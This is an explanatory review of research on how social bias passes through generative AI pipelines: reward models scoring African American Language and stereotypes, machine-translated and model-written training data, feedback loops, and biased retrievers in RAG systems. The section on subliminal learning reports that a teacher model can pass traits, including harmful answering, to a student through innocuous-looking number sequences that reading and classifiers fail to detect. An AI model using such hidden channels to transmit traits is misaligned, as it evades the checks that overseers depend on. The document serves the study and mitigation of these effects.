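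This experiment is close to an ideal test for inheritance because only the base model changed, and the scores changed with it. Neither base model is neutral, so the experiment measures the difference between the biases the reward models inherited, not all the inherited bias in either. Christian and colleagues also used a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Full retraining might have narrowed the gap further, just as it weakened the planted bias that Salman and colleagues studied. Nobody used the reward models to train chatbots and compared the results.

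Ranking "freedom" above "love" is a difference in values, and a chatbot with that ranking could still treat all groups alike. It would become a group bias if, for example, the reward model favoured words of communion in descriptions of women and words of agency in descriptions of men. Christian and colleagues cite research that found this pattern in human-written recommendation letters, but they did not test reward models for it.

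### Scoring African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola, et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language (AAL). The study used 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Software translated the prompts and answers from White Mainstream English into AAL, using rules for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

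All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL version, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. With the original wording, one of the models scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues also kept the prompt in AAL and changed only the dialect of the answer. Every reward model gave higher average scores to answers in White Mainstream English, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. Training on these scores would push a chatbot to answer AAL speakers in White Mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six finished language models all favoured standard continuations, even after text in AAL. But the scarcity of AAL in pretraining data could have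 caused this even without a reward model.

The results were much less consistent for text written by people. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 AAL texts, mostly tweets, alongside versions that people had rewritten in White Mainstream English. Six models scored White Mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAL significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Some of the penalty in the main experiment may therefore come from awkward translation. In an earlier test, AAL-speaking students rated the naturalness of social media posts produced by the spelling software at only 3 out of 5, though they thought it kept the meaning well. The tweets are an imperfect test too, because they have no prompts and don't resemble a chatbot's answers.

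It is also unclear whether AAL speakers want replies in AAL, since some users in earlier research preferred not to get them. Even if speakers don't want them, the loss of accuracy is still a problem, because it means the reward models were worse at recognising a helpful or safe answer.

### Why a later study found no consistent penalty

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested ten reward models, several of them newer, and got a different result. The models scored correct answers to 1,200 reasoning questions, each written in both AAL and White Mainstream English, with the same answer for both versions. Average scores differed significantly between the dialects for eight models, but five scored the White Mainstream English version higher and three the AAL version. When Elle pooled the models' scores, questions about algorithms scored higher in White Mainstream English, while questions about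 logic and planning scored higher in AAL. Mathematics showed no clear difference. All these effects were small. Because each model has its own scale, the models with the widest range of scores affect the pooled figures most.

Mire and colleagues compared different answers, which is what a reward model learns to do, while Elle compared scores for the same answer to two different questions. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine how scores for different questions should relate. If a reward model adds half a point to every answer to an AAL question, this multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor and doesn't affect which answer the chatbot learns to give.

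Preferences that change direction by topic therefore don't contradict the penalty that Mire and colleagues found, and they are weaker evidence of what a chatbot will learn. A better follow-up would keep the question fixed and compare answers written by native speakers of each variety, which would avoid both the unnatural translations and the need to compare scores across prompts.

Elle also scored fragments of words on their own, as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Fragments found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher on average than those found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". The difference is hard to interpret because the fragments differ in meaning as well as dialect.

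### Dialect gaps at the other stages

*The Dialect Tax* also tests for gaps before and after the reward model. The earliest is in the tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens a language model processes. AAL tweets needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions, so they take slightly more computation to process. Indian and Singaporean English, however, needed fewer tokens than the standard text.

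Elle tested whether the tokenizer caused the difference in accuracy by giving nine language models the same questions split into single characters. The gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, so how words are split after training does not seem to explain the gap. But the models had all been trained on ordinarily split text, so the experiment can't show what they would have learned with another tokenizer.

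For pretraining, Elle calculated gradients, the changes that training on a text would make to a model's parameters. The gradients for the AAL and standard versions of the same question had an average similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 between unrelated questions in standard English. Elle interprets this as a sign that dialect is harder for models to learn from. However, putting random capitals in the standard version gave almost the same figure, 0.34. The measure evidently depends heavily on spelling and form, so a low value does not prove that a model has missed the shared meaning.

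The models' performance provides more direct evidence. All nine base models were worse at predicting the AAL versions, with perplexity roughly 1.75 times as high on average. In a separate test, all eight chat models answered fewer questions correctly in AAL. With step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 91.1% to 88.0%, and that of the much smaller Llama 8B fell from 55.9% to 50.2%.

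Elle concludes that the disadvantage accumulates at every stage. The experiments find differences at each stage, but they can't show that one stage passes its bias to the next, because Elle trained no models. If AAL is rare in the data for every stage, each could develop a gap independently. That would be shared-cause bias, and correcting the reward model would leave most of it in place.

### Stereotypes that cancel out in the average

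Reward models can also favour stereotypes while appearing neutral overall. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 16 dedicated reward models and 11 language models whose preferences can be converted into scores. One test, StereoSet, supplies a sentence such as "My professor is a Hispanic man" and two continuations, "He came here illegally" and "He is a legal citizen". Converted from log-odds to percentages, the results for Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, were:

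| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The overall figure of 51% is nearly balanced only because opposing tendencies cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the opposite of either. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured its opposite.

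Two tests of the same kind of bias can disagree. ArmoRM-8B gave nearly balanced scores on WinoGender, where paired sentences differ only in a pronoun, but on StereoSet it scored the gender stereotype higher about two-thirds of the time. WinoGender results also depend on how the test is run. Among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, adding an instruction to complete the sentence reversed between 9% and 32% of the choices. Changing only the batch size reversed between 2% and 20%, so small differences on this test mean little.

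Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that models with higher RewardBench scores were more likely to avoid racial and religious stereotypes, but not gender stereotypes. The relationship for race and religion disappeared when they compared models within the same base-model family. This fits Christian and colleagues' findings about values, but it is weaker evidence because models in one family often also share preference data and developers.

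Reward models that avoid stereotypes can also score irrelevant text too highly. OffsetBias-8B, trained on data designed to reduce bias in evaluation, had the strongest tendency among the high-ranked models to avoid racial and religious stereotypes. It also scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 69% of pairs. This may be defensible when the relevant sentence is insulting, but InternLM2-7B, which behaved similarly, also scored irrelevant sentences slightly above relevant ones that contradicted the stereotype. A chatbot trained on such scores might learn to change the subject. InternLM2-7B mostly stopped scoring irrelevant sentences higher when the prompt explicitly asked it to continue the text, so even this result depends on the prompt's wording.

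### From biased scores to biased output

Demir and colleagues traced bias from reward scores into a trained language model. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. The reward model gave the same answer a higher score if the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. A uniform increase would not affect training, as explained above. But the increase was larger for answers written in response to those prompts, so the reward model's ranking of answers could also change with the person's race or gender. Standard training with this reward model improved answers overall but amplified the bias, widening the difference in quality between groups.

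Demir and colleagues correct for this by making the scores comparable. Suppose one prompt concerns a male patient and another a female patient with the same problem. Software changes "he" to "she" in the answer about the man, so that the reward model can score both answers under the prompt about the woman. It then does the same in reverse. Any remaining difference in score must come from the answers, not the prompts, and training penalises it. The researchers apply the penalty only where race or gender should not affect the advice. The penalty reduced the differences between groups without lowering overall quality, and the model still adapted its answers where race or gender was relevant.

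Video generators provide even clearer evidence of inheritance. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one video generator with different reward models. The human preference data behind those reward models favoured images of white people, and the reward models amplified its social biases. When the prompt specified only "a person", the generator showed more men after fine-tuning with a reward model that favoured men, and more women after fine-tuning with one that favoured women. The difference must come from the reward models, since the starting generator was the same. Other AI models labelled the apparent gender and ethnicity of the people in the videos, so the exact size of the shifts is uncertain.

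Developers also use reward models without further training, for example to pick the best of several images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that race and gender predicted the scores of image reward models, and concluded that selecting images this way applies a demographically skewed filter. The same filter would apply if developers used the scores to choose training images for the next generator.

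### Base models, annotators and the amount of data

A developer can compare candidate base models for bias before building a reward model on one of them. Choosing one from a different model family than the chatbot's might avoid reinforcing the same values twice. This would probably do less to reduce gender stereotypes, because most of the reward models Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested favoured them.

More preference data reduces the base model's influence but increases that of the annotators, the people who choose between answers. As the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models grew more alike, they converged on the preferences in the data, which may also be biased. Developers rarely publish much about who their annotators are. Mire and colleagues suggest that AAL is underrepresented in preference data, which would help to explain the lower accuracy. Adding pairs written and judged by AAL speakers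 would address that more directly than adding more of the usual pairs, but it would not settle whose preferences should count when groups disagree.

The content of the pairs also matters. Cai and colleagues changed which groups appeared in the preferred images, and reward models trained on the new data shifted a video generator's output in a chosen direction. Developers could use this to offset a known skew, but they would have to decide what balance to aim for.

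The order of training may limit how much bias any reward model can remove. *Aligning to What?* (2025) tested language models for covert bias, meaning worse judgements about people who use AAL even when nobody mentions their race. Training with human feedback did not reliably remove this bias, and supervised fine-tuning beforehand made it harder to change. Giving the reward more weight, through a larger β in the steering formula, reduces a base model's bias only if the reward model favours the opposite answer, and increases it if the reward model favours the same answer.

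## Training data written or labelled by earlier models

Generative models increasingly learn from text and images that other models produced. Some of this synthetic data gets in by accident, when web crawls pick up machine-translated pages. Developers also add it deliberately when they have one model caption another's training images, train a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers, or train a model on its own output for several rounds. Researchers have shown directly that a student can inherit a trait from its teacher. For translated pages and captions, they have measured separate steps of the process but not the whole process.

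### Machine-translated pages

Free translation software has been online since 1997, and website owners have published much of its output. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of the web this output makes up, using pages that Common Crawl collected between December 2017 and February 2020. They found 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages that were translations of each other. In the original crawl, 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had at least one counterpart in another language.

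Sentences with versions in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic measure of translation quality than sentences with versions in only two. This suggests that software translated most of the sentences found in eight or more languages, which are especially common in languages with little text online. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of web content in those languages.

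Much of the machine-translated web text in smaller languages seems to start as low-quality English articles, on subjects like deciding to be happy, which somebody translates in bulk to earn advertising money. A model that learns a smaller language from the web will therefore learn partly from these translations and less from what the language's own speakers write. This creates a regional bias even if every translation is accurate.

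It is less certain that these pages pass on gender stereotypes. Google Translate's stereotyped choices of "he" and "she" appeared in translations from Turkish into English, whereas the bulk translation seems to go mostly out of English. Software translating from English into Spanish has to make a similar guess, since "the doctor" becomes either "el doctor" or "la doctora". Thompson and colleagues did not count such guesses or train a model on the translated pages. There is good evidence that the web contains a lot of machine translation and that translation software has made stereotyped guesses. It is plausible, but still an inference, that language models become more stereotyped by learning from the translated pages.

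Some tools for selecting training data may increase the share of machine translations in it. LASER, a program that developers use to find matching sentences in different languages, rated machine translations as closer to the original than human translations, by about 2.8% on average, so a developer who keeps the best matches will tend to keep machine translations. Thompson and colleagues also relied on LASER, so they may have overestimated the amount of machine translation. According to *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Google researchers worried about training their translation model on its own output and began to watermark its translations.

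### Captions written by models

Developers may replace poor alt text with descriptions from a captioning model, a practice known as recaptioning. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested two captioning models for gender bias. They masked words such as "girl" in each caption and had a classifier predict the person's gender from the remaining words. Both models were trained on human-written captions, but their own captions revealed more about gender than those did, by 3.6 points on the researchers' scale. One model also used words for the wrong gender in 5% of its captions, and the other in 11%.

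*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* by Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. A captioning model called LLaVA mostly wrote "person" or "they", even about people who clearly looked male or female. Its instructions were to describe only the person's activity or emotion, which may account for some of this.

If captions exaggerate gender cues, an image generator trained on them may learn stronger stereotypes. If they leave gender out, the generator gets fewer examples of what "woman" and "man" mean, and it learns what a "person" looks like from whoever is in the pictures. But neither study trained a generator on recaptioned images, so these effects are again inferences. The evidence on model-written labels, such as the educational ratings behind FineWeb-Edu, has the same gap.

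### Replacing real biographies with synthetic ones

Distillation is training a student model to imitate a teacher's output. In a closely related practice, a model learns from text it wrote itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 3,600 biographies of people in six professions. The share written by the model itself varied between 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and the rest were real. Because the total stayed the same, the amount of data can't explain the results.

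After training on data that included synthetic biographies, the model got better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, but the increase was usually larger for men. Most of the synthetic biographies came from prompts designed to introduce bias, for instance by contrasting men with women, so these results are better evidence about the possible effects of biased synthetic data than about the effects of ordinary synthetic data.

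However, the widest disparities in hiring recommendations came from the set of biographies written from a prompt that gave no cues about gender. Li and colleagues suggest that uneven numbers of men and women in the synthetic data contributed to this. But Llama had written more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect, which should have helped the model with women's biographies. The way the biographies described women probably mattered more than how many there were.

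The direction of the effect also depended on the model. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 89,600 biographies, with half of them replaced by synthetic ones, its recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men, and its hiring recommendations shifted towards women. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had already trained the model to be sensitive to gender bias and that the synthetic data strengthened this tendency, which would mean that each model's existing tendency grew stronger.

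Li and colleagues tried three remedies: warning the model that a text may be biased, masking words that name groups, and penalising differences between the embeddings of real and synthetic text. Each helped on some tasks, but none worked consistently.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Masking and filtering assume that a bias is visible in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it. Their main experiment had five steps:

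1. Give a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, by prompting or fine-tuning it. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher write sequences of numbers.
3. Discard any output that doesn't match a strict format.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. This is the student.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that student models trained on the output of a GPT-4.1 teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite over 60% of the time. Students of a teacher with no favourite named it 12% of the time. Only the teacher's trait differed, so the gap of about 50 percentage points comes from the inherited preference.

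Teachers also passed on traits through code and written-out mathematical reasoning, and a teacher that gave harmful answers produced students that did the same. Cloud and colleagues could not reliably detect the traits in the data, either by reading examples or by using language models as classifiers.

The effect depends heavily on the base model. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same partly trained model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, states that the effect depends on the two models having the same base model or behaviourally matched ones.

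A simple linear model helps to explain this. Suppose the student's output for an input x is w · x, where w is its list of weights. The teacher started from the same weights and then changed by d, so its output is (w + d) · x. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

change = η × (d · x) × x

where η is a small positive number. To check whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, take the product with d:

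d · change = η × (d · x)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever x is. If the student had started from different weights, v, the product would be η × [(w + d − v) · x] × (d · x), which can be negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks, for a single, sufficiently small training step. Their result gives the direction of the change, but not its size or which traits the student will pick up.

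A favourite animal is much simpler than a social bias, and the researchers note that more complex traits need further study. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that innocuous-looking text can also carry social bias. They found this in several model families, though the effect depended on how compatible the teacher and student models were.

Developers should probably worry most about hidden bias when they train a model on the output of another version of itself. A student with an unrelated base model is more likely to pick up stereotypes that are visible in the teacher's text, and filters can remove at least some of those. *Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes models, leaves open whether synthetic data hides bias or compounds it. Subliminal learning suggests that it can hide bias.

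### Copying examples or returning to a default

A model can also produce biased data because of the examples in its prompt. Hospitals and banks that have few records may give some to a language model and ask for more. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, describe the result as a mixture. In simplified form:

output = (1 − α) × the model's default + α × the examples

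The default is what the model would write without examples, and α, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the examples. Recasens and colleagues measured how the output changed as they altered the examples, though they did not estimate α. In all four language models they tested, the share of synthetic records about Black people rose roughly in proportion to the share in the examples. The output followed the examples much more closely with 80 examples than with 20. More examples normally make synthetic data more realistic, but they also make the model copy any skew more closely.

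The models also copied patterns that involved race and sex together. In one experiment, Recasens and colleagues made high incomes more common among Black women and white men in the examples, and less common among white women and Black men. IBM's Granite model reproduced this pattern in its synthetic records. An audit that compared only men with women, or only Black people with white people, could miss it because the changes partly cancel out.

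When the input leaves out a person's gender, the image model uses its default. Dogan and colleagues used LLaVA to describe photographs and Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate new pictures from the descriptions. In a dataset of facial expressions, 59% of the happy people looked female in the original photographs, compared with 92% in the new pictures. The share who looked Asian fell from 16.4% to 0.7%. The gender of the person in the new picture matched the original barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In the formula, α for gender was close to zero.

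People in the new pictures also tended to look younger, a default much like DALL·E 3's. Such defaults don't always follow stereotypes. Women became more common across all the emotions, which fits the stereotype that women are more emotional, but they also became more common in pictures of sport. LLaVA labelled the people in the new pictures as well as describing them, so its mistakes could affect these figures.

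The formula predicts that if a model keeps receiving its own output as examples, its bias will drift towards the default, whether it starts above or below it. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) found some support for this with Google's Gemma 2 2B in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*. They prompted the model with different sets of instructions and fed its output back as the next prompts for three rounds, without retraining it. On an embedding-based measure, bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 in the set that started lowest and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 in the set that started highest.

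Kattamuri and colleagues put the model's own level at 0.11 to 0.13. But the highest set was still well above that range after three rounds, so it is too early to say that the sets would converge. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and occupations, rose from 0.200 to 0.342 in the lowest set and barely changed in the highest (0.542 to 0.535). The sets could be drifting towards a default on this measure too, but that default would be far above the lowest set's starting point.

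### Training on generated data, once or repeatedly

A bias can keep growing with each retraining because one model's mistakes enter the next model's training data as if they were correct. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found in *Fairness Feedback Loops* that performance, fairness and the representation of minorities can all decline over generations of models, even if the first dataset is unbiased.

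Chen and colleagues got much more mixed results with images. They took about 2.8 million captioned pictures and replaced between 0% and 100% of them with pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the same captions. They then trained versions of CLIP on each mixture and compared how well they matched captions to pictures for different groups of people. As the share of generated pictures rose, the gap between age groups widened, the gender gap narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed about the same. Half of the results had no clear trend.

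Chen and colleagues suggest that biased replacements may have changed little because the real pictures were already skewed. In the validation set, 3,166 pictures showed lighter-skinned people and 318 showed darker-skinned people. The researchers also note that Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to blur faces, which may have kept CLIP from learning about gender or age. Image generators have improved since then, so developers can't count on blurred faces to reduce bias.

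Wyllie and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues replaced pictures only once and based every new picture on a caption from the original dataset. The pictures' subjects therefore stayed the same, and no generator was trained on another generator's mistakes.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a language model over several rounds on biographies it had written itself. They first trained a small version of Qwen2.5 on 27,752 real biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then had the model write a replacement set, trained it on that set, and repeated the process. In one version of the experiment, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones. The gender gap below measures how unevenly the model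 recognised the professions of men and women. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Round | Gender gap (completed biographies) | MMLU | Gender gap (whole biographies) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
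| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the gap grew while the MMLU score hardly changed in one version and fell only slightly in the other. But with completed biographies, the gap grew most in the fourth round, when the model had already lost much of its general knowledge.

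With whole biographies, the gap eventually returned almost to where it started. This isn't much of an improvement, because the gap between groups can shrink when a model gets worse for everyone. By then, the model's MMLU score was no better than chance, and its accuracy at identifying professions had dropped from 80% to 72%.

Proskurina and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the model in each round, so that only the data carried over. The gap still rose, to 17.9 with completed biographies and 18.9 with whole ones, so the synthetic text alone was enough to pass the bias on. However, the model has half a billion parameters, far fewer than those in use today.

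### When a loop amplifies, holds steady or dampens bias

A simple calculation shows what matters most in a training loop. Let h be the bias in data from people, b the bias in the current training data, and r the share of the next training set that comes from people. Suppose a model's output is more biased than its training data by a fixed amount δ. The next training set then has a bias of

next b = r × h + (1 − r) × (b + δ)

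If r is above zero, the bias eventually settles at

b = h + δ × (1 − r) / r

Suppose men make up 60% of the doctors in real photographs, and each generator produces a share of men 2 percentage points higher than the share in its training data. If half of every training set is real and the rest comes from the previous generator, the share of men in the data settles at 62%. If only a tenth is real, it settles at 78%. With no real photographs, it rises by 2 points each round until nearly all the doctors are men.

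If δ is zero, the model reproduces the bias of its data, and the bias stays constant. If δ is negative, the loop reduces the bias. Blurred faces may have had this effect on gender bias in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. *Data Feedback Loops*, which gives a more general analysis, similarly finds that loops are more stable when a model's bias stays close to that of its training data and when people label a larger share of the examples. Guidance in image generators makes loops less stable by exaggerating what is typical.

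Real loops are less regular because δ can change from round to round. The calculation also allows for some amplification when half the data are real, and Li and colleagues observed it. In each round they mixed new real biographies with an equal number of synthetic ones, and recommended salaries still rose for men and fell for women. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* describes an experiment in which GPT-2 became more politically skewed, especially to the right, each time it trained on news articles it had generated. Overfitting should reduce δ by making the model copy its data more closely, but neither it nor two other countermeasures stopped the skew from growing.

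Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, found that fresh human data slowed the loss of variety in a model's output but did not stop it. Even if a group keeps its share of the data, the model could portray its members in fewer and fewer ways.

The human data can change too. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that if a chatbot keeps serving one group badly, its developer will collect fewer queries from that group. The next model then has less data about that group and may serve it even worse. In the formula, h gets worse with each round, so adding more data from the remaining users would not help. The developer would have to collect text from the people who stopped using the chatbot.

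## Search engines, retrievers and recommenders that feed generative models

Ranking software affects generative models during and after training. Votes on a website can decide which pages enter a training set, and a search component can pick the documents a chatbot reads before it answers. Developers also use language models as rankers in place of older recommenders. A ranker can put a group at a disadvantage by placing that group's documents slightly lower than others, even if it removes none of them.

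### Exposure and position

People pay most attention to the top of a list. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the importance of a position as the fraction of users who examine the item there, and a document's exposure as the attention it can expect to receive. Researchers often estimate exposure with a position discount:

exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

The formula gives first place a value of 1, third place 0.5, fifth place 0.39 and twentieth place 0.23. *TFROM* (2021) applies it to recommendations but also cites research in which users largely ignored even the item in fifth place, so the formula may overstate how much attention low-ranked items get.

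Small differences in relevance can lead to much larger differences in exposure. In an example from *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), two groups of items have average relevance scores of 0.35 and 0.33, but the second group gets 25% less exposure.

The effect is more extreme when the results go to a language model. Suppose a search returns 20 equally relevant biographies, 10 of men and 10 of women. Men take the first five places, women take the next five, and the rest alternate, starting with a woman. A language model that receives only the top five results gets no biographies of women, even though the average positions differ only slightly (9.5 for men and 11.5 for women) and the formula gives women 41% of the exposure (2.86 of 7.04 units).

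In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz (2024) assume that a language model pays equal attention to the first k documents and none to the rest. They point out that an ordinary ranker returns the same list every time, so if k is five, the document in sixth place never reaches the model, however many people ask the question. They tried drawing the order partly at random, so that similar documents took turns near the top. Moderate randomness usually left answer quality about the same and occasionally improved it, while nearly random lists made it worse.

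A small test in *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) had a result close to the invented example. A standard ranker chose five biographies for each question about role models or leaders in a field, from a collection with equal numbers of biographies of men and women. Women got 12.5% of the exposure and 13.4% of the citations in the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A ranker that aimed for equal exposure raised women's share of citations to 63%, but the share of people the model cited correctly from the supplied text fell from 86.5% to 61%.

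### Search results and autocomplete

Researchers studied ranking bias in search engines long before chatbots used them. In 2015, Kay, Matuszek and Munson compared image search results for occupations with employment figures. The results exaggerated gender stereotypes and showed too few women overall. Changing the mix of men and women in the results also shifted people's estimates of the mix in the occupation itself.

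Noble (2018) criticised Google for racist and sexist search results and autocomplete suggestions. Zajko recounts that Google took steps to remove them but replied that the results and suggestions reflected its users' behaviour and interests. In effect, Google was claiming that its search engine only reproduces what people already want. But people mostly click on results near the top, so a ranker that learns from clicks is partly learning from its own earlier rankings.

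### Votes that choose training pages

OpenAI used popularity as a sign of quality when it built WebText, the training set for its 2019 model GPT-2. It collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). OpenAI later used Reddit-linked pages as examples of good writing for GPT-3's quality filter, so the same votes influenced the training data of both models.

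A model trained on pages selected by Reddit votes inherits any bias the votes introduced. A page may be missing because Reddit's ranking shows already popular posts to more people, who can then vote for them, or because nobody on Reddit cared about its subject. Since the cutoff was only three, which links users posted probably mattered more than how Reddit ranked them. Researchers could train one model on every linked page and another on an equal number of pages above the cutoff. This would measure the effect of the votes, but not the effect of relying on Reddit users to choose the links.

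### Changing the retriever and measuring the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a generative model answers questions using documents that a retriever fetches. Many retrievers use an encoder, called an embedder, and fetch the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Older retrievers such as BM25 match words instead.

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, tested how far an embedder's bias carries into the answers. They wrote questions that a man's or a woman's name could answer equally well, such as a request for a famous athlete who broke multiple records, and political questions with a liberal and a conservative answer. Their scale runs from −1, for only men or only liberal answers, to +1, for only women or only conservative answers. The ordinary embedder scored −0.25 on gender and −0.43 on politics. Some of the results for language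 models with and without it were:

| Model | Gender, no retrieval | Gender, with retrieval | Politics, no retrieval | Politics, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | −0.81 | −0.52 |

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the embedder to favour women or conservative views to varying degrees, and connected 20 versions for each topic to six language models. The bias of the answers followed a straight line:

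answer bias = s × retriever bias + the model's own bias + noise

Here s is the model's sensitivity to the retrieved documents. Llama 405B's answers were balanced only when the embedder favoured women, with a score of +0.32. A straight line between that point and the original system gives an answer score of about −0.36 for a neutral embedder. By this rough estimate, retrieval contributed 0.28 of the original 0.64 bias, and the rest would remain even if the retrieved documents had no skew.

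Because only the retriever changed, this experiment shows that a retriever can cause bias. The experiment can't establish how much of the bias measured with the ordinary embedder came from the embedder itself, because the measure also includes any imbalance in the documents it searched. When Kim and colleagues kept the embedder and changed the mix of documents, the answers also shifted linearly. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) offers a way to isolate one kind of retriever bias by comparing the political lean of the articles retrieved for left-leaning and right-leaning queries. An unbiased retriever should return a similar mix for both, even if the collection itself leans one way.

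The models were less sensitive to embedder bias on politics than on gender, and they differed more from one another. Balanced political answers required an embedder bias of 0.04 for Llama 405B but 0.40 for Llama 8B and 0.53 for Mistral, so a correction tuned for one model could overcorrect another. One other model was so biased, and responded so little, that changing the embedder could not balance its answers. Where the correction worked, it reduced retrieval quality only slightly.

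Kim and colleagues gave each model a single document. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the test to several, choosing which group filled each position:

answer bias ≈ constant + w₁ × bias at position 1 + … + wₖ × bias at position k

This formula predicted the bias of new combinations in 17 of 24 settings, with four language models. Each position mattered less as the number of documents grew. Some weights were negative, so documents favouring a group in those positions moved the answers slightly away from that group. Equal attention to the top k documents is therefore only an approximation. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a model that refuses every question scores zero on this measure, so a low score alone is not evidence of fairness.

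Retrieval can also widen differences in accuracy. In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) had models write short encyclopedia articles from their titles and compared them with the real articles. For geography, retrieval with BM25 improved Gemma 2 9B's articles on average, but the gap between the best- and worst-served of four popularity groups rose from 8.3 to 20.8 points. Retrieval narrowed the gaps on some other tasks. The direction of bias also varies. In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a model a choice between a man and a woman who were both irrelevant to a topic. Basic retrieval increased an existing preference for the woman from 0.06 to 0.17.

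### When a model resists what it reads

Large models often do not adopt stereotypes from ordinary retrieved pages. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, asked models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped sentences, with and without web pages in the prompt. Contriever, in the last column, is an embedding-based retriever.

| Model | Agreed, no retrieval | With BM25 | With Contriever |
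|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 22.6% |

The two Llama 3 models started at the same level, so their initial bias can't explain why only the smaller one got worse.

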